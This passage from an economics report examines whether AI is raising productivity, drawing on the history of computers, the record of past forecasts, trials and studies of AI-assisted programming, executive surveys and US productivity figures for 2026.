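| Making computers | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
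| **Labour productivity growth** | **1.36** | **1.54** | **2.43** |

On these figures, computers already supplied half of productivity growth in the period when Solow could not see them in the productivity statistics. The puzzle was why productivity growth from other sources was so slow. Crafts concludes that economists had expected too much too soon, since computers had already contributed more to productivity growth than steam ever did.

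### Making computers and using them

The table's first row is capital deepening, driven by the falling price of computers. The second is TFP growth in the industries that made computers and chips. These industries were only about 2.5% of the economy in 1996–2001, but their productivity grew extremely fast. Together, the two rows account for the entire speed-up in productivity growth in the late 1990s.

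Earlier estimates were lower. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two-thirds of the speed-up to computers. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, put the contribution for 1995–98 at 1.07 points a year, of which 0.63 came from using computers. Their figure for computer use is lower mainly because they define income more broadly. They include the value people get from durable goods they own, which makes computers a smaller share of the total.

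Neither row includes spillovers like those in the rebuilt factories of the 1920s, where users gained more than their new equipment alone could explain. Such spillovers would appear under "everything else", which did not rise. But that finding depends on which data are used. Figures from a year earlier showed TFP growth outside computer production more than doubling, to 1.13 percentage points a year in 1996–2000. The table's equivalent for 1996–2001 is 0.47, and a 2013 estimate for 1995–2004 is 0.90.

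During the boom of about 1995 to 2004, American labour productivity grew by about 3% a year, twice its pace in the previous two decades. Bakker and colleagues quote estimates that using computers contributed 0.78 percentage points of this and making them contributed 0.72. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh noted that information technology had contributed less since the dot-com crash of 2000. After 2004, productivity growth fell back to about 1.5% a year, even as smartphones and cloud computing spread. The boom left productivity about 14% above its earlier trend but did not permanently raise its growth rate.

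### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that official statistics can make the delay look worse than it is and the later boom look better. To use a new technology well, a company has to redesign jobs, retrain staff and reorganise its data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work as an input but mostly do not count the result as output, although it is an investment, like a new building.

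Suppose a company's 100 workers make goods worth a total of 100 a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the company around a new technology. In the third year everyone makes goods again, and output rises to 115.

| Year | Goods produced | Uncounted reorganisation | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
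| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 115 | 0 | 115 | 110 |

In years 1 and 2 measured productivity is too low because the statistics leave out a tenth of what the workers produce. In year 3 it is too high because they also leave out an asset the company is now using, which cost 20 to create. If wear and the return on that money come to 5 a year, the company's inputs are worth 105 instead of 100, and its true TFP is 115 ÷ 105, or about 110. Measured productivity rises by 28% in year 3, while true productivity rises by 10%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in a J shape.

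The uncounted spending may be large. David reports that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, partly because of the learning involved. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred the size of such investments from companies' stock-market values. They estimated that, with uncounted investment linked to computer hardware and software included, American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. Their method could overestimate this investment in a boom, because overpriced shares would look like evidence of it.

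### Can a delay excuse any disappointing figure?

If successful technologies show low productivity at first, supporters of a new technology can explain away almost any bad result. The length of the historical delays also depends on the starting date. Steam's delay was about 80 years from Watt's patent but nearly 140 from Newcomen's engine, and the delay for computers was about 44 years from the first commercial machines but only about 25 from the microprocessor. Steam, electricity and computers also all succeeded, and a technology that never raises productivity would look much the same in its early years. David, although sympathetic to the theory, accepts that companies can spend heavily on ideas that fail.

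But the J-curve explanation can be tested, partly by looking at the amount of uncounted investment. If that investment stays at a constant share of output, it lowers the measured level of productivity but not its growth rate. To lower measured growth by one percentage point every year, it has to increase by about 1% of output every year. In today's American economy that means an extra $320 billion in the first year and about $1.6 trillion a year by the fifth. Spending on that scale should show up in surveys of how staff spend their time and in training and consulting budgets.

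Companies that reorganise should also gain more than those that only buy the technology. Studies of computers mostly support this. They first found surprisingly high returns, but much of the excess disappeared once researchers accounted for training, skilled staff and reorganisation. The evidence for whole industries is weaker. A study covering 1974–91, cited by Crafts, found no clear effect of computer investment on an industry's TFP.

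Finally, if the J-curve explains today's disappointing figures, measured productivity growth must pick up once companies finish reorganising around AI and their uncounted spending levels off. Anyone who uses the J-curve to defend those figures should therefore say roughly when they expect the upturn.

### How AI differs

The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* attributes past delays in productivity gains to gradual technical improvement, slowly falling prices and the time needed to reorganise. The first two are much smaller obstacles for AI. Steam users waited decades for a better engine and then had to buy it, whereas an improved AI model can reach every user within days through the phones, laptops and internet connections they already have.

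AI can therefore spread faster than steam or electricity did, although the Future Skills Centre's *Artificial intelligence and employment* forecasts that adoption rates won't differ much from those of earlier technologies. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as adoption. An insurer can give its staff a chatbot in a week. But if the chatbot drafts decisions on claims in a minute and a manager still approves them once a week, customers wait about as long as before. Like the mill that replaced its steam engine with one large motor, the insurer has bought the technology without reorganizing the work. Changing who approves claims and who is liable for mistakes takes longer than introducing the chatbot.

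Making computers supplied about two-fifths of computers' contribution to US productivity growth when that contribution peaked. The United States may gain less from making AI equipment, because Asian factories make most AI chips.

The industrial revolution is a precedent for the hope that AI will speed up research. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that it mattered most because it produced a new method of invention, which sped up technological progress in the long run. If AI does the same, its effect on productivity could last longer than the nine-year boom from computers.

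## How accurate have past productivity forecasts been?

Since 1970, American productivity growth has slowed, sped up during the computer boom, and slowed again. Each time, most official, academic and private forecasters kept predicting something close to the old rate. Their forecasts were too high for both slowdowns and too low for the boom. They missed by between 1 and 2 percentage points a year, which is as much as AI adds in most of the forecasts described earlier.

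### The three turning points

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares economic forecasts for Congress and publishes a record of how accurate they were. According to CBO's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023), labour productivity in businesses outside farming grew 2.8% a year in the 25 years before 1974 and about 1.5% a year from then until the mid-1990s. It grew more than 3% a year from 1997 to 2005 and 1.4% a year from 2006 to 2022.

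The table compares these averages with long-run forecasts made before or near each turn. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) compiles the forecasts from the 1970s and 1990s. The Council of Economic Advisers advises the president, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters mostly covers economists at banks, companies and universities. A positive error means the forecast was too high.

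| Forecaster | Date | Forecast (% a year) | Outcome (% a year) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1970 | 2.8 | 1.5 | +1.3 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1997 | 1.2 | Over 3 | About −1.8 |
| CBO | 1997 | 1.2 | Over 3 | About −1.8 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1997 | 1.4 | Over 3 | About −1.6 |
| CBO | 2006 | 2.4 | 1.4 | +1.0 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 2006 | 2.4 | 1.4 | +1.0 |
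| Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh | 2006 | 2.6 | 1.4 | +1.2 |

The errors are approximate because the forecasters used slightly different measures of productivity and CBO's periods do not exactly match the forecasts' ten-year periods. The Cato Institute's *Could CBO Be Underestimating GDP Growth* gives growth of 1.3% for 2006–15, the decade the 2006 survey covered, which makes the survey's error slightly larger.

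In the 1970s, the Council lowered its forecast to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. It reached the right figure five years after the slowdown began. Households and businesses may have taken much longer. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, infers from their behaviour that they did not adjust their expectations to the first slowdown until the early to mid-2000s, during the boom that followed it. That inference depends on a model of the business cycle.

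In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder estimated trend productivity growth at 1.1% a year, the average of the previous 23 years, just as the fastest growth in decades was beginning. Official forecasts changed little until 1999. In early 2000 CBO raised its forecast from 1.8% to 2.3%, the Council of Economic Advisers raised its forecast from 1.3% to 2.0%, and the survey average rose from 1.7% to 2.4%. By then most economists credited information technology with the boom, but the technology industry slumped soon afterward (Oliner and Sichel 2002).

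Forecasters in 2006 had seen nine years of fast productivity growth. The Philadelphia Fed's *A Rebound Is Expected in the First Quarter* (2006) reports that the survey's ten-year forecast had slipped only from 2.50% to 2.44%. *The Sources of the Second Surge of U.S. Productivity* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2006) forecast 2.6% and saw "little evidence to suggest that the technology-led productivity resurgence is over". The trustees of the Social Security pension system expected only 1.7%, which Jorgenson and colleagues called quite pessimistic. Even that was probably too high, because it covered the whole economy, where productivity usually grows more slowly than in business.

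Most forecasters in 2006 had the same data, used similar methods and made the same mistake, so their close agreement was no sign that they were right.

### Why forecasters learn slowly

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces these forecasts well. Each year, forecasters behave as if they compare the latest productivity growth with their estimate of the trend and move the estimate 11.5% of the way towards the new figure:

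new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

Suppose trend productivity growth rises from 1.5% to 3%, and productivity then grows by exactly 3% every year. After one year, a forecaster who follows the rule estimates the trend at 1.7%. The estimate reaches 2.2% after five years and 2.6% after ten, which is only about 70% of the way from 1.5% to 3%.

It is reasonable to revise trend estimates slowly when the data are erratic. Productivity growth in a given year typically differs from its average by about 1.5 percentage points, which is as large as the changes in trend that forecasters are trying to detect. Edge and colleagues also tried a rule that revises its estimate about twice as fast. It gives a trend of 0.8% at the start of 1997, just before the boom took off, and 3.2% at the start of 2004, two years before the next slowdown began by CBO's dating. The slower rule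 gives 1.0% and 2.6%, which are also wrong but by less.

Forecasters also had to work with figures that later changed. Government statisticians first estimated that productivity grew by 0.7% in 1996, but two years later they put the figure at 2.5%. They cut the 1994 figure from 2.2% to 0.5% within a year, and later raised it to 1.3%. The data available in early 1997 suggested that productivity growth was slowing. With the data as revised by 2004, the same rule would have put the 1997 trend at 1.7% instead of 1.0%. Some of the later revisions came from a change in how statisticians measure GDP, which nobody could have predicted by studying the economy.

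Revisions to official productivity estimates are still large. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in March 2026 that productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.8% in the last quarter of 2025. The bureau later lowered this to 1.8%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Economists also struggle to predict productivity growth for quarters that have already ended. They expected 3.0% for the third quarter of 2025, but the first official figure was 4.9%, according to The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*.

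### Forecasts tied to a technology

Some economists had studied computers or another technology in detail, so they had more evidence than past averages alone, but their forecasts were not clearly better.

| Forecast | Growth forecast (% a year) | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 2000 | 2.25 | 3.2% in 2001–05 | About 1 point too low over five years |
| Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2002 | 2.2 over ten years | A little over 2% | About right |
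| Gordon, 2003 | 2.5 | Growth slowed after 2005 | Too high |
| US energy agency, 2004 | 2.25 for 2002–25 | Roughly 1.7% to 1.8% | About 0.5 points too high |
| Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2006 | 2.6 over ten years | About 1.4% | 1.2 points too high |
| Gordon, 2016 | 1.2 for 2015–40 | 2.0% in business since late 2019 | Too low so far |

Around 2000, enthusiasts for the "new economy" argued that information technology had permanently raised productivity growth. Growth stayed fast for several more years but then slowed. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was the best-known sceptic. He put trend productivity growth at 1.85% in 1999, raised it to 2.25% in 2000, partly because of the new GDP methods, and raised it again to 2.5% in 2003. Productivity grew much faster than his 2.25% estimate for five years after he made it, but the slowdown after 2005 brought the decade's average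 closer to that estimate and left his 2003 figure too high.

Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2002) forecast annual productivity growth of 2.2% for the next decade, with a range of 1.3% to 2.9%. Their central figure was about right, partly by luck, because a few years of much faster growth offset several of much slower growth. By December 2004, after more good years, they had raised the forecast to 2.6% in *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?*, and they repeated that figure in 2006. The 2006 range of 1.4% to 3.2% only just included the outcome, because their pessimistic case assumed a return to the slow growth of 1973–95, which is almost exactly what happened.

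The EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency, forecast productivity growth of 2.25% a year for 2002–25, with a low case of 1.8%. Actual growth was near the low case. The EIA's error was smaller than that of most forecasts made in 2006, partly because 23 years is long enough for fast and slow periods to offset each other.

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon forecast that output per hour would grow by only 1.2% a year until 2040, because digital technology was less transformative than electricity or the car. So far this looks too pessimistic. Business productivity grew by 2.0% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2025, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*. But Gordon's forecast is for the whole economy, not just businesses, so the gap would be smaller than 0.8 points on a comparable measure, and the forecast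 still has 14 years to go.

Companies and consultancies made bolder claims in the 2010s, usually in a form that is hard to check. In 2012 General Electric published a paper on the "industrial internet", its name for factory machines, engines and turbines that share data. The company, which sold both the machines and the software, calculated what would happen to incomes if this technology raised American productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year. The calculation was conditional, so no outcome could prove it wrong. As a forecast for the following decade it would have failed, since productivity growth averaged 1.4% over 2006–22, with no sign of a one-point increase.

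The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2017 that automation could add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points a year to global productivity growth up to 2065. It also estimated that half of all work activities could be automated by 2055, give or take 20 years. These estimates are too vague to score. The 40-year range for automation is compatible with almost anything that could have happened by 2026.

### Why the technology did not decide the outcome

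Forecasters who study a technology can still end up extrapolating. The three scenarios that Jorgenson and colleagues published in 2006 mostly apply averages from three different periods:

| Scenario | Period averaged | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1973–95 | 1.35% |
| Central | 1990–2004 | 2.57% |
| Optimistic | 1995–2004 | 3.18% |

The forecast therefore depended largely on the choice of period. CBO also bases its TFP forecasts on historical trends. The Cato Institute calls this lazy, but the results of Edge and colleagues' faster-learning rule suggest that giving more weight to recent years would not have worked better.

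Their scenarios also show that knowing the future of computers would have helped little. Optimists expected a new generation of chips every two years, and pessimists every three. By the paper's own formula, the difference in how quickly the industry improved its products explains only about 0.2 points of the 1.8-point gap between the highest and lowest forecasts. The rest comes about equally from differences in how far businesses shifted their investment towards computers and similar equipment, and in how much TFP grew elsewhere in the economy.

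The technology businesses bought and how they used it therefore mattered much more than what engineers could build. General Electric's calculation has the same weakness. Sensors on a turbine may show that it needs repair, but output rises only if the owner has staff who can act on the warning and a reason to change the maintenance schedule. For the same reason, better AI models alone do not settle the disagreement between Acemoglu and the economists with higher forecasts.

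Events unrelated to technology can matter even more. *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP*, from the Washington think tank CEPR, compares CBO's 2015 view of the economy with its 2005 view. CBO had lowered its estimate of how fast business output could grow. Fewer working hours accounted for 0.43 points a year of the reduction, and weak investment after the housing crash accounted for 0.37. Slower TFP growth, down from 1.50% to 1.33%, accounted for only 0.17. Someone who had predicted technological progress perfectly in 2005 would still have overestimated growth by about 0.8 points a year.

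Working hours affect output rather than output per hour, so they matter less for productivity forecasts. But weak investment reduces both output and output per hour. CBO also links the slowdown after 2006 to the severe recession of 2007–09, slower growth of the labour force and possibly a slower spread of new technologies between companies. It says economists still do not fully understand the causes.

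### How large would AI's effect have to be?

Forecasts made at the turning points had errors close to the worst on record, and those made at other times did better. A reasonable estimate of the typical error over ten years is about 1 percentage point a year, though it rests on only three turning points. GDP growth forecasts have a similar record. CBO (2015) found that its five-year forecasts since the early 1980s had missed by 1.2 percentage points a year, but those errors also reflect recessions and changes in the number of workers.

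Current official forecasts differ by nearly as much. The White House, in *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), expects the economy to grow 3.0% a year over 11 years. CBO (2026) expects the economy's capacity to grow 2.1% a year to 2030 and 1.8% a year after that. The gap of about 1 percentage point is more than twice the 0.4 points that Goldman Sachs added to its growth forecast to account for AI.

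An effect much smaller than 1 point would also be difficult to find in the national figures afterwards. If productivity growth varies by about 1.5 points from year to year, the average over *n* years has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √*n*. By a common rule of thumb, an effect stands out once it is at least twice the standard error, which takes (3 ÷ effect)² years:

| AI's effect (points a year) | A forecast of about that size | Years needed |
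|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Acemoglu | 900 |
| 0.4 | Goldman Sachs, net effect by 2034 | 56 |
| 1.0 | Aghion and Bunel, past technologies | 9 |
| 1.5 | Goldman Sachs, full adoption | 4 |

These times are too short because they assume economists know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. If economists have to estimate that growth rate from an earlier period of the same length, the times double. Data revisions and recessions add further delay. Acemoglu's forecast is therefore almost impossible to confirm from national statistics. Studies of individual companies and industries can detect smaller effects by comparing those that use AI with those that do not.

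In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), forecasters raised their ten-year forecast for productivity growth from 1.6% to 1.8%. Optimism about AI could explain the increase, but so could a run of good productivity figures, since these forecasts usually follow recent data.

With a typical error of 1 percentage point, a forecast of 1.8% should come with a range of about 0.8% to 2.8%, and roughly one outcome in three would still fall outside it. That range is wide enough to include both no effect from AI and a gain of 1 point a year. A forecaster could justify a narrower range for AI's contribution, but only by showing that the forecast's inputs, especially adoption, are better known than those of earlier forecasts.

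Past forecasts have missed in both directions, so their errors are not a good reason to shift the whole range of forecasts up or down. CBO and the Federal Reserve tended to underestimate economic growth in the 1980s and 1990s and have tended to overestimate it since 2000. People who corrected for the latest error often made the opposite one. Gordon, for example, raised his estimate shortly before productivity growth slowed and published his most pessimistic forecast a few years before it picked up again.

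## What has AI done to productivity so far?

AI's measured effect on productivity gets smaller at each step from a single task to the whole economy. Programmers who use AI write far more code but release only somewhat more software. Most executives have seen no change in their company's productivity, and American productivity is growing about as fast as its average since 2019.

### Single tasks

Experiments from 2023 mostly found clear productivity gains. In the customer-service study that Acemoglu used, an AI assistant saved staff about 14% of their time. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review in which most estimates of the gain on single tasks fall between 15% and 50%.

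The best-known exception is a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. According to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks in open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

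In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial took part, along with 47 new ones.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

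A negative figure means AI saved time. Neither of the later results is clearly different from zero, but METR thinks both understate the saving. Many programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

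Leaving a few such tasks out of a trial can hide most of the gain. Suppose a programmer has eight ten-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and two twenty-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI then reduces the total from 120 hours to 80, a saving of a third. If the programmer leaves out the two long tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

METR concludes that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. Better tools have made this kind of trial harder to run, so researchers increasingly have to rely on what people say about their own work. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The difference makes sense if people use AI partly for extras they would otherwise have skipped.

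Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed programmers down. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in that trial had misjudged AI's effect on their work.

### From writing code to releasing software

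Programmers usually submit their changes as a pull request, a batch of code that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

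AI may have caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, using coworkers' output in the same months to remove changes that affected everyone. They estimate that AI raised output by about 46%. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, and could have come from AI too, for example through better models or automated code review, or from something else. If the output of developers who adopted AI would otherwise have changed in the same way as their coworkers' output, AI multiplied it by between about 1.5 and 2.1.

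The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain could have been due to chance. This difference may help explain METR's first result, since the programmers in that study worked on mature projects.

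The company is also close to a best case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools. Spending on the main tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or roughly $19 per pull request. This cost is small compared with a developer's pay, but a count of pull requests doesn't include it.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The company coped mainly by having AI review the code:

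| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality did not collapse. But that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

Demirer and colleagues tracked software further, up to its release. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used public activity and internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI coding tools. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the increases after about six months for three kinds of tool.

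| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Sum (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 66% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

Comparing 180% more commits with 30% more releases slightly overstates the gap, because agents working alone add commits but cannot release software. Without those agents, commits rise by about 145%. The averages also count every developer equally, but agents working alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. The total amount of code therefore grew by less than the averages suggest.

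Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, has risen since mid-2025, but people's use of new apps in their first three months has not. The share of new apps with almost no users has also risen.

### Why more code does not mean as much more software

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. A simple calculation suggests this is plausible. If writing code is a third of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, coding time falls by 64%. That saves 21% of the total time, so the same staff can produce 27% more releases.

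On this reading, the gap is consistent with forecasts like Acemoglu's, which weight each saving by the task's share of the economy. It is a problem for anyone who treats a gain in coding as a gain for the whole job. It also means that automating the remaining work would be more valuable than speeding up coding further. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, reports Demirer's view that AI could take over some of these later steps, but that companies first need to change workflows designed before AI.

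The company that He and colleagues studied removed one bottleneck, human code review, within months. Whether that was a real gain depends on how well AI reviewers catch mistakes.

For the software industry, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, half the value that Acemoglu and the Anthropic Institute's model use for the whole economy. If 0.25 applied everywhere, making a fifth of all work free would raise output by about 35%, not the 56% calculated earlier. Software may not be typical, though, and part of the gap between code and releases could have other causes. Some of the additional code may not be worth much, and counting releases misses improvements within them, since a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one.

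The two studies differ on why the gains have grown. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain among early users of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The study by He and colleagues found that output rose as each developer used AI more, with no clear extra gain for AI users after any new model. Its test for an effect of new models was weak because few developers were still working without AI by then. The cause matters for forecasts because gains that come from practice take each company months to achieve.

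Other estimates for programmers vary widely. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised code contributions by only 3.6%. Early-career developers showed no significant benefit, whereas weaker performers gained most in the 2023 experiments.

At the other extreme, Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this would make an Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive overall, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa's estimate is lower than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. Others at METR disagree with this analysis.

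### What executives report

Company surveys cover industries that use AI to write emails and summarise documents rather than to produce software. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four national surveys, which helped the researchers reach real executives rather than the impostors who often fill in paid online questionnaires.

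On average, 69% of the companies used some form of AI. Asked about the previous three years, 89% of executives said that AI had not affected their company's productivity, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. They expected more from the next three years:

| | Productivity gain, past three years | Expected gain, next three years |
|---|---|---|
| All four countries | 0.29% | 1.4% |
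| United States | 0.2% to 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Britain | 0.2% to 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 0.2% to 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The American forecast comes to about 0.75 percentage points a year, which is several times Acemoglu's figure and half of Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points for full adoption.

These averages are imprecise because executives chose from five broad answers. Yotzov and colleagues counted a gain of up to 5% as 2.5%, and any gain above 5% as 7.5%. For the next three years, 12% of executives chose the top category. Counting their answers as 15% instead would raise the average forecast from 1.4% to about 2.3%.

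The survey also defines productivity as sales per employee, adjusted for price changes. If AI saves an accountant an hour a day but the company sells no more and employs the same number of people, the correct answer is "no impact". AI may therefore have saved time on individual tasks, but the result suggests that most companies had not yet turned that time into more sales or lower staffing.

Light use is another likely reason. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Estimates of how many companies use AI depend heavily on how the question is asked. In this survey, 78% of American companies used AI, but the Census Bureau's figure for December 2025 was 18%.

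Executives on these panels have predicted their own sales for the coming year fairly well, but that is weak evidence that they can predict the effects of a new technology. British executives had already raised their forecast from 1.5% to 1.9% during 2025.

Evidence from Denmark is similar. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), cited by Yotzov and colleagues, found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment up to 2024, for individual workers or for workplaces. This is only indirect evidence about productivity, because gains could instead go into higher profits or easier workdays.

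Both studies mostly cover the period before companies widely used AI agents. But in October 2026, Apollo's chief economist still saw no financial payoff outside the technology industry.

### American productivity in 2026

Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to official figures reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Forecasters had expected 2.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). An annual rate assumes the quarter's pace lasts a full year, so productivity rose about 0.9% in those three months.

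A single quarter's productivity growth means little because the rate varies so much. It was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.8% in the next. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

The table compares that year with earlier periods, some of which overlap. The first figure comes from CBO, the second from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the third from Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*.

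| Period | Productivity growth (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 2006–22 | 1.4 |
| Late 2019 to late 2025 | 2.2 |
| Early 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Productivity has clearly grown faster than it did in 2006–22. But growth did not speed up further in the latest year, when AI agents spread and AI investment soared. The yearly comparison slightly understates the trend because it starts from an unusually strong quarter.

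Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would be a better sign that AI makes its users more productive, but the 1.3% growth in 2024 came before AI agents were common.

### What data centres add to GDP

To calculate GDP, statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. Suppose an American company builds a data centre for $10 billion, spending $6 billion on servers made in Taiwan and $4 billion on American construction and equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion, even if nobody ever uses the data centre.

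Building data centres has less effect on productivity than on GDP, because productivity depends on the builders' hours as well as their output. Construction directly raises output per hour only if the people working on the data centres produce more per hour than the average worker.

Once a data centre is running, wasted AI spending mostly does not inflate GDP. If a business buys $100 of AI services and sells no more as a result, statisticians add $100 to the seller's contribution to GDP and subtract $100 from the buyer's. The economy gains only if the service lets the buyer produce more or use fewer other inputs. Sales to consumers and foreign customers, however, count in full.

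American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. The economist James Hamilton writes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment again made a big contribution, but that its net effect was more modest because companies imported much of the equipment. The main improvement on the previous quarter came from inventories, goods that companies had produced but not yet sold. A build-up of inventories is not evidence of any effect from AI, and it can reverse in the next quarter.

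### Is AI behind the faster growth?

The timing of the recent acceleration in productivity does not fit AI as the main cause, although news reports often link the two. The Standard, for example, reported that productivity grew quickly in the third quarter of 2025 "as businesses invested heavily in artificial intelligence". Investment and productivity did rise together, but Haver Analytics dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. In February 2024, the Census Bureau found in its survey that only 5% of businesses, with 9% of employees, used AI. For those businesses to have raised national productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.7% on their own, their productivity would have had to grow about 14 percentage points a year faster than before.

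AI's estimated contribution is also too small to explain the acceleration. American executives' answers imply that AI added about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth up to the end of 2025, less than a tenth of the acceleration. A calculation based on software gives a similar figure. Software is about 2% of the economy, so if 30% more releases meant 30% more software from the same resources, the gain for the whole economy would be about 0.5% in total, by Hulten's theorem. The official figures may understate AI's contribution because they don't count investment in reorganisation, as in the J-curve, but this cannot explain why those figures rose.

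Several economists instead point to weak hiring. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), Matthew Martin of the consultancy Oxford Economics explains that the labour force is growing slowly, so growth in total hours worked has slowed while output has stayed strong. Official figures fit this explanation. BLS estimated that output grew at an annual rate of 1.7% in the second quarter of 2026, while hours grew at only 0.3%.

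This does not explain how companies produced more with so little additional labour. One possibility is that companies that hire few beginners end up with a more experienced workforce. But Nicole Cervi, an economist at the bank Wells Fargo, argues in the same article that the frozen job market may hold productivity back, because people are not moving to jobs that suit them better. AI could also be the reason for the weak hiring, but American executives estimated that it had reduced employment by only 0.09% over three years.

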